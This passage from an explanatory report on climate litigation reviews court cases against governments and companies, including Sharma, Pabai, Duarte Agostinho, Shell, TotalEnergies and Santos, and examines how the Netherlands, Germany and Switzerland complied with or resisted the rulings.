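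Four months later, in *Klimaatzaak*, the Brussels Court of Appeal ordered the same 55 percent cut in emissions. It saw no conflict with the separation of powers when international standards exist. The Spanish judges accepted that some countries would do less than the EU's joint target of 55 percent, whereas the Belgian judges treated 55 percent as a minimum for Belgium. The Spanish reading fits EU law better, but it meant no court tested whether Spain's own share was fair.

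Other courts have rejected the idea that they can never review climate policy. New Zealand's High Court surveyed foreign rulings and concluded that neither the global nature of the problem nor the small effect of one country's efforts made climate policy a "no-go" area. Ireland's Supreme Court could quash a climate plan without much difficulty because a statute set out what the plan had to contain.

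### No duty of care for core policy in Australia

Australian claimants have tried suing under the ordinary law of negligence, as Urgenda did when it first won in The Hague. They must show that the government owed them a duty of care, broke it and so caused them harm. Australian courts generally refuse to recognise such a duty when it would require judges to assess "core" government policy, such as how to spend public money.

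In *Sharma*, eight young people sued to stop the environment minister from approving a coal mine extension. In 2021 a Federal Court judge held that the minister owed Australian children a duty to avoid injuring them through the mine's emissions. All three appeal judges reversed this in March 2022, for different reasons. Chief Justice James Allsop thought the duty would draw courts into policy questions they were unsuited to decide. The other two put more weight on the remote link between one mine and injuries decades later, the huge number of possible victims and the minister's role under the statute.

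In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pabai v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2025), Pabai Pabai and Guy Paul Kabai sued on behalf of the people of the Torres Strait, a group of low-lying islands between Australia and Papua New Guinea. They argued that the government should have set emissions targets in line with the best available science and a limit of 1.5 °C. Justice Michael Wigney ruled against them in July 2025 but accepted much of their evidence. He found that:

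- climate change had ravaged the islands through flooding, erosion and salt in the soil, and had damaged sacred sites and the islanders' traditional way of life;
- the government had known for some time that the islands were especially vulnerable;
- the targets set in 2015, 2020 and 2021 were inconsistent with the cuts needed to meet the Paris temperature goal, and the government had "paid scant if any regard to the best available science" in setting them;
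- a new government had taken some account of the science when it set a stricter target in 2022.

The claim failed mainly because the judge considered emissions targets core policy. He said earlier rulings obliged him to treat core policy decisions as unsuitable for a court, because judges have no proper criterion for deciding whether such decisions are reasonable.

That is hard to reconcile with his own findings, since he had just compared the targets with the science and found them inadequate. He answered that a reasonable government may also consider economic, social and political factors. Scientific evidence can establish that a target falls short of what 1.5 °C requires, but not how expensive a stricter target must be to justify the shortfall. The Dutch courts dealt with a similar difficulty by ordering only the minimum that governments themselves had described as necessary. The islanders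 had no comparable figure for Australia alone.

The judge also found that the islanders had not proved causation. Any extra emissions under the weak targets would have caused an "extremely small and almost immeasurable" rise in temperature, and he could not conclude that this had materially contributed to the damage. He stressed that the small effect did not justify the targets. One climate scientist who gave evidence compared the reasoning to that of a taxpayer who stops paying because the government will not notice. Claiming damages made causation harder to prove, because the islanders, unlike Urgenda, had to connect particular decisions to harm they had already suffered.

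Finally, Australian negligence law does not compensate people for the loss of their culture, which was the main harm the islanders claimed. The judge said they would have to rely on advocacy, protest and the ballot box unless the law changed. They appealed, and AAP's *Appeal puts climate duty of care back in the spotlight* describes a four-day hearing in Melbourne. In early December 2026, *Stand with Uncle Paul and Uncle Pabai*, on their campaign site The Australian Climate Case, still described the appeal as under way.

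A group of farmers and other residents in New South Wales won in Australia's highest court by relying on a statute. A planning commission had let MACH Energy expand a coal mine, which would add about 870 million tonnes of emissions, 98 percent of them from burning the coal after it was sold. The law required the commission to consider conditions to minimise greenhouse gas emissions as far as practicable. The commission had not considered any such conditions for the exported coal, and on 7 October 2026 the High Court held by three votes to two that its approval was invalid (Drugmand 2026, *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*).

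The judges did not have to decide how much Australia should emit, or even whether the mine should go ahead. In November, Norway's Supreme Court ruled on a similarly narrow point, finding that the state was wrong not to assess the climate effects of opening three oil and gas fields in the North Sea (Säfvelin, 2026, *Klimatorganisationer vann mot norska staten*).

### Suing other countries, and suing too soon

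In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people from Portugal complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Portugal and 32 other states. They said wildfires and heat had kept them indoors and made them anxious, and that all 33 governments were contributing to the danger. The court dismissed the case on 9 April 2024, the same day it ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen.

The complaint against the 32 foreign states failed because the claimants were outside those states' jurisdiction. A state owes Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, which normally means people on its territory. The court recognises exceptions, such as when a state controls land abroad or its agents hold someone there, but the claimants accepted that none applied. They asked the court to extend jurisdiction to people harmed by a state's emissions. The judges refused, saying that almost anyone in the world could then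 claim rights against any European government, which would turn the Convention into a "global climate-change treaty".

The complaint against Portugal failed because the claimants had not first sued in Portuguese courts. International human rights courts require claimants to use the remedies available at home, partly so that national judges can establish the facts. The young claimants argued that no effective remedy existed, but Portuguese law offered several ways to challenge government inaction. The Swiss women had litigated for years in Swiss courts and lost before they went to Strasbourg. They had also sued only their own government, so the court had no difficulty with jurisdiction.

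The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child had taken a broader view of jurisdiction in 2021, when it accepted, in a complaint by Thunberg and other children against five countries, that a state may be responsible for the effects of its emissions on children abroad. It still dismissed the complaint because the children had not gone to national courts first. The European Court declined to adopt the broader view, saying that the committee used a different notion of jurisdiction.

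### Which defeats would happen elsewhere

Some of these claims failed because of rules that other countries do not have, or because the claimants brought them in the wrong form. Others would have been hard to win almost anywhere.

| Defeat | What might let a similar claim go further |
|---|---|
| *Carvalho* | A looser EU standing rule, or a case that starts in a national court |
| *Aurora* | An association that asks only for a declaration |
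| *Juliana* and *Lighthiser* | A single law or decision that a judge can strike down |
| *Giudizio Universale* | A challenge to the national plan in the administrative courts |
| Spanish Supreme Court, 2023 | A widely accepted minimum for Spain itself |
| *Sharma* and *Pabai* | A statute, or a change in negligence law |
| *Duarte Agostinho* | A case against Portugal alone, brought first in Portugal |

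*Carvalho* and the first *Aurora* suit are the clearest examples of suits that failed for reasons specific to one legal system or for reasons a later suit could fix. The refusal to apply negligence law to core government policy also depends partly on the legal system, since Dutch and Belgian judges have used their own negligence rules against national climate policy.

The lack of an agreed national share weakens climate suits generally. The Spanish and Australian judges worked in different legal traditions and used different doctrines, but both faced claimants who wanted a stricter target and had no accepted figure for their country's share. A judge in that position can easily call the question political.

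Causation is another obstacle, because a single country's emissions have a small effect on any particular person. Claims for damages are therefore likely to be hard to win, even where negligence law is generous to claimants. Claimants do better when they ask a court to prevent a risk, as in *Urgenda*, or to review a decision that a statute already regulates.

Territorial jurisdiction is the hardest obstacle to overcome. The Portuguese claimants could still sue Portugal, but redrafting their claims against the other 32 states would not make them admissible. Most of the emissions that endanger the claimants come from countries whose governments owe them no duty under the European Convention on Human Rights.

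### Judges, parliaments and voters

Most of these doctrines reflect a worry about democracy. Deep emissions cuts determine whose fuel becomes more expensive, which workers lose their jobs, and how much people give up for others who live abroad or have not been born. Voters cannot remove judges who strike the wrong balance, as they can a government. A court also hears mainly from the parties to the case, while a government has to find money for hospitals and pensions as well. If judges base their order on a constitution or a human rights treaty, a newly elected majority may be unable to reverse it.

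Justice Dag Mattsson made a version of this argument in his dissent in *Aurora*. He would have barred Swedish courts from hearing even an association that wanted only a declaration. A declaration would not formally bind the government, he reasoned, but ministers would wonder how free they still were to disagree with it. He foresaw "problematic tension" between judges and politicians. Nordlander replies that judges who followed this logic could avoid almost any politically sensitive case.

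The objection is particularly strong when claimants rely on a pledge. Many governments accepted the Paris Agreement because it did not oblige them to achieve their targets. If a judge later uses domestic law to make a target binding, voters and parliaments face an obligation they were never asked to approve. Nollkaemper mentions the argument that courts should not indirectly impose obligations that politicians declined to accept. Governments might also respond to such rulings by promising less.

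The usual reply is that courts enforce limits that legislatures have accepted. The Irish parliament decided what a climate plan must contain, and lawmakers in New South Wales told planners to consider emissions. European states ratified the Convention and agreed that judges would interpret it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court said that democracy is more than the will of the majority, and that courts complement the democratic process by ensuring that governments obey the law (paragraph 412). Elections also offer little to some of the people most at risk, such as the few thousand residents of the Torres Strait Islands, who live in a country of more than 27 million.

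The strength of this reply depends on what the legislature accepted. It is close to a complete answer when judges apply a climate statute, because a parliament that dislikes the ruling can amend the law. It is weaker when they apply a broad right. European parliaments agreed to let judges protect private and family life, but few of their members can have expected that to include a carbon budget. The reply is weakest when the court chooses a number. The Dutch judges' constitutional duty to apply the Convention explains why they could hear *Urgenda*, but not why they ordered an emissions cut of 25 percent.

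The German and South Korean courts reduced the conflict by leaving the missing figures to parliament, so elected politicians still had to choose them and defend them in public. But parliament may choose a weak target, and the claimants would then have to go back to court without an agreed measure of what would be enough.

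## Suing companies over climate targets and net-zero pledges

Campaigners have also gone to court over the climate targets that many companies have set. Companies are not parties to the Paris Agreement or the European Convention on Human Rights, so claimants usually rely on ordinary civil law or consumer law. They argue either that a company owes people a duty of care and must therefore cut its emissions, whatever it has promised, or that its pledge misled customers or investors.

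Setzer and Higham count 434 strategic cases brought against companies since 2015 to advance climate action. The most common kind concerns misleading climate claims, often called greenwashing, and claimants have won more than 65 percent of the decided cases of this kind. Claimants have done much worse in suits to make a company change its whole climate policy.

### Shell: a duty without a percentage

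In May 2021 the Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its emissions to 45 percent below 2019 levels by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie had sued under the same article of the Dutch Civil Code that Urgenda used in its first win, and the court drew on human rights in deciding how much care a company owes.

The order covered emissions from Shell's own operations, from the energy it buys and from the fuels it sells. The fuels matter most because they fall under what accountants call scope 3, which Setzer and Higham note typically makes up 70 to 90 percent of the lifecycle emissions of oil products. Shell had to achieve the cut in its own operations but only had to make serious efforts towards it elsewhere. In setting the cut at 45 percent, the court applied a global average to a single company. The IPCC had estimated that the world's carbon dioxide emissions must fall by about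 that much between 2010 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions but overturned the order. Shell already had a target of halving emissions from its own operations by the end of 2030, which its chief executive, Wael Sawan, restated after the ruling (DutchNews.nl, 2024). The judges saw too little reason to think that Shell would miss this target, so they had no breach to prevent. The pledge helped Shell's defence, much as Norway's assurance about its oil fields later helped Norway at the European Court of Human Rights.

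The judges could not find a percentage cut that applied to Shell for emissions from the fuel its customers burn. A global average is a poor guide because companies sell different products. If Shell supplies gas to a power station that used to burn coal, Shell's total emissions rise while the world's may fall. The judges also doubted that an order would achieve anything, because Shell could stop reselling other companies' fuel to comply, and a competitor could take over those sales.

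The state had made a similar substitution argument in *Urgenda* and lost for lack of evidence, so another court might see that point differently. The missing percentage was the bigger problem, because governments had endorsed a percentage range for developed countries but never one for oil companies. Setzer and Higham mention recent research on how to calculate targets by sector, which may help later claimants, though governments have not yet accepted such a method.

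Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target means little. The court heard both sides on 22 May 2026. Shell argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). As in *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court will not consider new facts (Insurance Journal, 2026).

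The case was still pending in mid-October, when Donovan (2026), a longtime Shell critic, wrote about it in *Big Oil on Trial*. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the Advocate General, the court's independent adviser, is expected to publish an opinion by early 2027, and the judges are expected to rule in the second or third quarter of that year. Even if Milieudefensie wins, Shell would have only about three years before the 2030 deadline.

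Milieudefensie has sued Shell again, building on the appeal court's remark that Shell's planned investments in new oil and gas fields "may be at odds" with what one can reasonably expect of oil companies (paragraph 7.61). A judge could order Shell to stop opening new fields, and would not first have to calculate the company's share of global emissions cuts. But Milieudefensie also wants an order to cut emissions between 2030 and 2050, which again raises the problem of what percentage to require.

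### BMW and Mercedes: no carbon budget for a carmaker

Three directors of the German group Deutsche Umwelthilfe tried to extend *Neubauer* to companies. They argued that BMW and Mercedes-Benz cars would use up so much of the carbon budget that the state would later have to severely restrict people's freedom. They calculated a budget for each company and asked the courts to stop both from selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030.

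The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed the claims on 23 March 2026. It ruled that nobody had allocated a carbon budget to individual companies (Knapp and More, *German Court Rejects Bid to Ban Mercedes and BMW’s Fossil-Fuel Cars*, 2026). Neither the Paris Agreement nor the German climate statute provides a basis for calculating one, according to Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private-Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026). The judges left that task to the legislature. Both companies were complying with the existing rules. Gibson Dunn, which represented Mercedes, notes in *Germany’s Federal Court of Justice Rejects Climate Cases Against German Automakers* (2026) that EU law allowed sales of fossil-fuel cars until at least 2035.

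The complaints against the German states had failed in 2022 because of the same gap. The carmakers were also one step further from the harm, since parliament, not BMW, would impose any later restrictions on people's freedom.

The court held that EU emissions limits for car fleets left no room for stricter duties under civil law. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, objects that those limits are relative and do not cap total emissions, so a carmaker can meet them and still emit more by selling more cars. The objection is fair, but it would not have given the claimants an emissions budget for BMW.

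The ruling may not matter much in other countries. Verfassungsblog (2026) says the claim is so specific that it would be hard to replicate elsewhere, although it calls the court's general remarks strikingly restrained. Linklaters expects differently structured claims to remain possible even in Germany (*Germany's Federal Court of Justice draws the line on corporate climate change*).

### Cases on their way to trial

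Other courts have been more willing to hear such claims. In July 2025 Italy's Court of Cassation ruled that the ordinary civil courts could hear a suit by Greenpeace Italy and others against the oil company ENI. In February 2024 a court in Rome had refused to hear *Giudizio Universale*, the suit over Italy's national emissions. The separation of powers protects a company less than it protects the state, because a company cannot easily claim that its investments are acts of state sovereignty.

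In December 2025 a court in the Swiss canton of Zug agreed to hear a case brought by four people from Pari, a low-lying Indonesian island, against the cement producer Holcim. They want Holcim to cut its emissions quickly and to pay for climate damage. The court cited *KlimaSeniorinnen* as authority for applying the European Convention's rights to life and to private and family life to climate change. Swiss law lets such rights influence how judges interpret civil law between private parties, so a ruling against the Swiss state, such as *KlimaSeniorinnen*, may help people suing a Swiss company.

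Claimants and courts in the other new cases also draw on cases against governments. Setzer and Higham examined 25 suits over companies' overall climate policies and found that in more than 70 percent of them, claimants had cited rulings on governments' climate policies. Where courts or similar bodies had issued decisions, at least half of the documents cited such rulings.

Setzer and Higham found that courts had made significant preliminary decisions since 2020 in 30 suits over companies' overall policies or their contribution to climate damage, and had allowed half to continue. Allowing a suit to continue settles only that a court may hear it. New Zealand's Supreme Court has let one such suit proceed, although the government plans to shield companies from these claims. The US Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether Boulder, Colorado, and other local governments can seek compensation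 from ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law.

### Has any company had to change?

According to Setzer and Higham, no suit of either kind had led to an order to change behaviour or pay damages by June 2026. This is true only of orders that survived an appeal, because a 2021 ruling ordered Shell to change its behaviour. That order took effect immediately, but the appeal court overturned it three and a half years later.

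The record is also thin, because only two of the cases that got past the preliminary stage had produced findings on the facts. One was the Shell case. In the other, the Peruvian farmer and mountain guide Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE because melting ice had swollen a lake above his home. The judges accepted that a polluter could in principle be liable, but they found too little evidence that a flood would reach his house. Pakistani farmers have since sued RWE and Heidelberg Materials over floods that ruined their livelihoods in 2022, so they do not have to prove a future risk.

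Both claims failed on the facts, but two cases are too few to show that such suits cannot succeed. The difficulties differed, since Milieudefensie had to establish the percentage by which one company must cut its emissions, while Luciano Lliuya had to prove danger to one house.

### TotalEnergies: an "ambition" on a sales page

The French oil company Total renamed itself TotalEnergies in May 2021 and advertised the change widely. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous sued over 44 of its messages about carbon neutrality, gas and biofuels. In October 2025 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2025) found three of them misleading. Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) describes the judgment as the first to hold a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy.

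All three messages came from the website where the company sells gas and electricity to French households, one of them from a page of "5 good reasons" to choose TotalEnergies. The messages described an "ambition" to achieve carbon neutrality by 2050 "together with society" or to be a major player in the energy transition. The company argued that an ambition is only a wish. The court replied that consumers would see no difference between an ambition and a commitment (paragraph 104).

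The court then asked what carbon neutrality would mean to those consumers. TotalEnergies had presented its goal as a response to climate change and linked it to the Paris Agreement in a report to shareholders. The judges concluded that the company's messages referred to neutrality for the whole world, as scientists and governments use the term. The International Energy Agency's 2021 path to global neutrality included no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved. TotalEnergies planned to keep investing in oil and gas and believed it could still become carbon neutral.

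The court objected that TotalEnergies' advertisements had not told customers about the company's own plan, so customers could think that buying from the company meant supporting a path that scientists recommended. The court expressly declined to judge whether the plan was sound (paragraph 130).

The challenge to the other 41 messages failed. Many of them did not contain the disputed claims, and the court treated most of the rest as general information about the company, such as posts about its new name or its climate reports. French consumer law covers only messages directly connected with selling to consumers. The court therefore never decided whether the company's claims about gas and biofuels were true.

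The penalties were small. TotalEnergies had to pay each group €8,000, remove the one message that was still online and link to the ruling from its sales website for 180 days. The court refused the groups' request that future climate advertising state the company's production plans and carry a warning about fossil fuels. The judgment does not prevent TotalEnergies from opening new oil fields.

### Santos: a "roadmap" for investors

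The Australian gas producer Santos told investors in 2020 that it would cut emissions from its operations and purchased energy by 26 to 30 percent by 2030 and reach net zero by 2040. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, sued in 2021. It argued that Santos had no credible plan, had left out emissions from future hydrogen production and gas exploration, and had relied on speculative carbon storage.

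Australian law treats a statement about the future as misleading if the speaker had no reasonable grounds for it. The gas company Santos described its targets in court as a "present intention" and "not a promise or prediction", according to e-mc2.gr's *‘Landmark’ greenwashing case against Australian gas giant Santos dismissed by federal court*. On 17 February 2026, Justice Brigitte Markovic dismissed every part of the greenwashing claim.

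*ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) explains that the result depended on the audience the judge imagined, a reasonable investor who was interested in climate change, had no scientific training and knew that an energy company's plans would change. Such a reader would understand from the word "roadmap" itself that the plans were uncertain. White & Case's *Australian Federal Court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* notes that Santos's climate report also distinguished between what would happen, what was conditional and what was more uncertain. The judge accepted that Santos had reasonable grounds for the targets, partly because it could document several years of work on them.

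She also held that investors would not assume Santos had tested a range of scenarios or done detailed market analysis. This seems generous to Santos, because investors are the people most likely to want such analysis. ACCR, which appealed in March 2026, says the ruling sets the standard for corporate climate claims well below what investors expect.

### What made the difference

Taken on its own, "ambition" is a weaker word than "target", yet TotalEnergies lost and Santos won. The surrounding text and the likely readers mattered more:

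| | TotalEnergies | Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Main wording | An "ambition" of carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society" | A "roadmap" to net zero by 2040 |
| Where it appeared | A website selling gas and electricity | An investor presentation and company reports |
| What readers would understand | The company was following the path scientists recommend for the world | The company had a plan for its own emissions that might change |
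| What the court examined | Whether the advertisements gave consumers a false picture | Whether investors were misled and the targets had reasonable grounds |
| Result | Three messages misleading | No statement misleading |

The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. French consumer law would probably not have applied to Santos's investor documents. If Santos had called its gas "clean energy" in an advertisement to households, an Australian judge would have had to consider how a less informed reader would understand the phrase.

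### Why a statement is easier to enforce than a target

In a suit over a misleading statement, the judge compares what the company said with what it knew and planned. Nobody has to calculate Shell's share of a global carbon budget or prove that one company's emissions flooded a particular village. The duty not to mislead is already in a statute, so the court need not create one. The remedy is also simpler, because a company can delete a web page within a month, whereas a court might have to supervise an emissions cut for years.

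A company can owe a duty of care without having promised anything, and in the duty-of-care claim against Shell, the company's own target worked in its favour. A greenwashing claim, by contrast, depends entirely on what the company said. The test is whether its statements were misleading when it used them, not whether it later kept its pledge. A company that had reasonable grounds for a target in 2020 and drops it in 2026 has not necessarily misled anyone, provided it stops advertising the target. The same limit would apply to an AI developer's safety commitments.

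A 2024 EU directive, which member states had to apply from September 2026, restricts advertising about future environmental performance. A company that advertises carbon neutrality by 2050 must have a detailed, realistic and public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check it regularly. The Paris court used the directive as a guide before it took effect. Under the directive, a consumer group may be able to challenge a weak plan as well as a misleading slogan, but only if the company advertises its goal.

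### Do these suits teach companies to keep quiet?

The most serious objection to greenwashing suits is that they may punish companies with imperfect climate plans and leave alone those with none, because a company that says nothing about the climate cannot mislead anyone about it. Hiding or dropping climate efforts to avoid criticism is called greenhushing.

There is some evidence that companies change their climate claims when challenged. The Brazilian airline GOL invited passengers to offset their flights by buying digital tokens. When the consumer group IDEC asked for information, it learned that GOL had kept selling tokens after 2022 even though the carbon-credit certifier Verra had prohibited them. GOL then ended the programme and deleted its publicity. After Greenpeace sued the oil company Woodside in Australia, Woodside put less emphasis on the Paris temperature goals when presenting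 its plans. The two sides have since settled.

Neither example shows a company giving up a sincere and workable target because it feared legal costs, which would be a real loss. Passengers lost little when GOL stopped selling dubious offsets, and the airline's silence did not prevent a lawsuit, which IDEC filed in December 2025. Woodside may only have stopped making a claim that it could not support.

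Setzer and Higham find that claimants are filing greenwashing suits less often than before, but the reason is unclear. Claimants may worry about discouraging companies from acting on climate, companies may be making fewer unsupported claims, or companies may have learned from earlier rulings how to make honest ones. Political hostility to corporate climate policy has grown over the same years, so a drop in pledges would not by itself show that lawsuits were the cause.

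Since the Santos ruling, lawyers have mostly advised companies to word their climate claims carefully rather than stop making them. Ashurst tells companies to explain terms such as "net zero" clearly and use them consistently, and Turnbull and colleagues recommend keeping good records of how a company set its targets. Companies that follow this advice will probably make vaguer promises with more qualifications, which would be more honest but harder to challenge in court.

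Governments can deal with much of the problem by requiring companies to disclose their emissions and any climate targets they have. Australia has been phasing in mandatory climate reports for many listed and unlisted companies since January 2025. A company covered by such rules cannot avoid scrutiny by removing a climate slogan, though it can still decide not to set a target.

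## How governments have complied with and resisted the rulings

Governments have rarely defied a climate ruling openly, but they have complied with rulings in different senses. A government complies formally when it passes the law or adopts the plan that the court required, and in substance when it meets the target. Whether the ruling had a causal effect is a separate question, because emissions might have fallen without it. The main rulings compare as follows:

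| Ruling | Formal compliance | Compliance in substance | Causal effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* (Netherlands) | Yes | Yes, by about half a percentage point | Some, mainly from closing a coal plant early |
| Bonaire (Netherlands) | One deadline missed, the next in July 2027 | Too early to tell | None yet |
| *Neubauer* (Germany) | Yes, and more than the court asked | 2030 target in doubt | Plausible but unmeasured |
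| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (Switzerland) | Partly, through laws older than the ruling | 2030 target likely to be missed | Little or none so far |
| South Korea | Yes, about half a year late | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Colombian Amazon case | Partly | No | Little sign of any |
| Brazilian fund and forest cases | Yes | Deforestation much lower but still above the target in 2025 | Small beside the change of government |
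| *Grande-Synthe* (France) | Yes | 2030 target within reach, according to the court | Some, but hard to separate from high energy prices |
| Net zero cases (UK) | Yes, with a third plan | Within the caps so far | Little sign of any |

### The Netherlands: a target met in a pandemic year

The Dutch government took most of its extra measures after it lost the *Urgenda* appeal in October 2018. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists several that ministers explicitly linked to the case. The government ordered the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam to close by the end of 2019 instead of 2024. Parliament passed a law to phase out coal power, and in March 2020 the government doubled that year's budget for green energy subsidies to €4 billion.

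Some of these measures came too late to affect emissions in 2020. Wind and solar farms take years to build, and a cap on the output of coal plants applied only from 2022. The government lifted that cap after six months, when Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe.

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25.5 percent below their 1990 level, so the country exceeded the reduction the court ordered by roughly a million tonnes. Lockdowns kept cars off the road, a mild winter reduced heating, and cheap gas displaced coal in power stations. Road traffic alone emitted several million tonnes less than in 2019, so the Netherlands would probably have missed the target in an ordinary year.

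The Netherlands might also have missed the target without the ruling. A coal plant of Hemweg's size can emit about 3 million tonnes a year. The country met the target by a million tonnes, and closing the plant would have saved more than that even if gas plants had replaced all its electricity. The Netherlands therefore seems to have needed both the court order and the pandemic to meet the target.

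International IDEA notes that emissions then rose again and the reduction fell below 25 percent. This happened in 2021 and did not breach the order, which covered only 2020. From 2022, high gas prices pushed emissions well below the court's limit.

The government has been slower to act on the Bonaire ruling of January 2026, although the district court ordered it to start at once, even if it appealed. It had until 28 July to report how much greenhouse gas the Netherlands could still emit under the Paris goals. Quell (2026) reports in *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* that the government submitted nothing by then. The climate minister promised to provide more information on Budget Day in September.

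The government had appealed in April and asked the Hague Court of Appeal to suspend the order in the meantime. On 24 November the court largely refused, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*. The state may leave international aviation and shipping out of its targets, but it must write binding targets for the rest of the economy into law by 28 July 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026), the judges made the exception because Greenpeace had not asked for an order on those two sectors.

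The two sides also disagreed about what existing law requires. The EU must cut its emissions by at least 55 percent by 2030, but the state's lawyer said this puts the Netherlands individually under "no more than" an obligation of effort. The Dutch climate statute requires ministers only to "strive" for the same figure. This helps explain why the government is resisting the order, which would require it to meet a target rather than only try to. The government now has eight months to get a bill through both houses of parliament, and it could still win the appeal.

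### Germany: stricter targets and weaker controls

The German court published its *Neubauer* order on 29 April 2021, and the environment ministry had a draft amendment ready by 12 May. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, the amendment parliament passed that June raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 percent below 1990 levels, added a target of 88 percent for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

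The court had asked only for better planning after 2030, so parliament did more than it had to. Its speed suggests that the ruling mattered, but there were other pressures. EU leaders had agreed on a stricter European target in December 2020, which would have forced Germany to do more anyway, and a federal election was due in September 2021. The ruling probably brought the change forward and may have made it more ambitious.

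Parliament later made these targets harder to enforce. Under the 2019 Act, if a sector exceeded its annual emissions limit, the responsible ministry had to propose an immediate programme to correct this. Transport and buildings both exceeded theirs, and in November 2023 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to adopt programmes for both. In July 2024 an amendment abolished the duty. The government now has to act only if forecasts show, two years in a row, that the country as a whole will emit too much by 2030.

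The cabinet approved the amendment in June 2023, before the defeat in court, so the defeat did not cause it. But environmental groups had already sued by June, and the amendment removed the rule they were relying on. The headline target of 65 percent stayed in the Act.

Campaigners have since used that target in court. In May 2024 the same regional court found the government's overall climate programme inadequate, and the Federal Administrative Court confirmed in January 2026 that the government had to add measures to reach 65 percent. The government adopted a new programme in March 2026.

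German emissions in 2024 were about 48 percent below their 1990 level. To reach 65 percent below by 2030, Germany must cut emissions by almost 3 percentage points a year, about twice its average pace since 1990. Greenpeace, Germanwatch and about 55,000 people, including Luisa Neubauer, have gone back to court because they think German climate policy no longer satisfies the 2021 order.

### Switzerland: claiming to have complied already

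Two months after *KlimaSeniorinnen*, both houses of the Swiss parliament adopted declarations accusing the European Court of judicial activism. In August 2024 the government said it remained committed to the European Convention but that Switzerland already met the ruling's climate policy requirements. It also rejected a wider right for associations to bring climate cases.

A state that loses at the European Court of Human Rights normally files an action plan, which explains how it will remedy the violation. Switzerland instead filed an action report, which is for states that consider the violation already remedied. *Watch this space, Take 2*, on EJIL: Talk!, explains that this amounted to a request to close the case.

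The Swiss position had some basis. The court had objected that no statute set a target for 2025 to 2030, and a revised CO₂ Act now required Switzerland to halve emissions by 2030. However, parliament had passed that Act on 15 March 2024, 25 days before the judgment, so the ruling was not the reason Switzerland closed this gap. The court had not considered the Act because it assessed Swiss law as it stood in February. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* says that parliament had also passed the other main laws Switzerland cited before the judgment.

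The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises the judgment, has reviewed the Swiss case three times:

- **March 2025:** In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the committee welcomed the new laws but kept the case open. It asked Switzerland to show that its policy relied on a quantified limit on emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise".
- **September 2025:** The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". It stopped examining adaptation and public information, and invited Switzerland to consider an independent body to monitor its climate policy.
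- **December 2026:** The committee again refused to close the case. It saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets, asked how the government would reach them and set the next review for December 2027 at the latest, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU* (2026).

The committee was much less demanding about the carbon budget in its second review than in its first. Switzerland had still only added up the emissions its existing targets would allow, without working out its fair share of the global budget. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025) complained that the committee had stopped insisting on a budget compatible with 1.5 °C.

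The committee said it was not in a position to settle how to calculate a national carbon budget, according to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9*. This is understandable, since its members are diplomats and the judges had not prescribed a method either. But the budget was the part of the judgment most likely to force Switzerland to adopt stricter targets. Heri (2025), in *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*, calls it arguably the most important obligation the court spelled out.

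On 30 September 2026 the government also told the committee that it would not set up an independent climate council to monitor its policy, as the committee had invited it to do. Boillet and Blattner's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026) describes this refusal as part of a pattern of resistance since the judgment. The government plans to strengthen existing monitoring instead and had commissioned an outside review of its climate policy, which the committee welcomed. Greenpeace Schweiz's *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (2026) points out that the committee still wants to know how Switzerland will monitor its policy without such a council.

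Switzerland's slow progress in cutting emissions is a bigger problem. In October 2025 Reto Burkard, the head of the government's climate division, told a conference that the country would miss its 2030 targets "massively". In August 2026 the environment minister, Albert Rösti, conceded that it would probably miss them (Bulleri, 2026, *Rösti*).

Switzerland planned to achieve a third of its emissions cuts, 34 million tonnes, by paying for projects abroad. By late 2025, two projects in Thailand and Ghana had delivered 13,649 tonnes, or 0.04 percent of that amount. Burkard said domestic measures alone would never have been enough and blamed parliament for choosing them. If the forecasts are right, Switzerland will miss the binding 2030 target that the court had faulted it for lacking.

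### South Korea and the risk of a missed deadline

South Korea's parliament missed the Constitutional Court's February 2026 deadline and amended the climate statute only in September. The delay could have left the claimants worse off.

When the South Korean court finds a provision incompatible with the constitution, it can leave the provision in force until a deadline, after which the provision normally lapses. The deadline puts pressure on parliament if the government wants to keep the provision. It helped the claimants who challenged the country's abortion ban, because parliament did not replace the ban by the end of 2020 and the ban ceased to apply. In the climate case, however, the incomplete provision also contained the minimum target for 2030. The claimants wanted to add targets to the provision, so they stood to lose if it lapsed.

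### Colombia, Brazil, France and the UK

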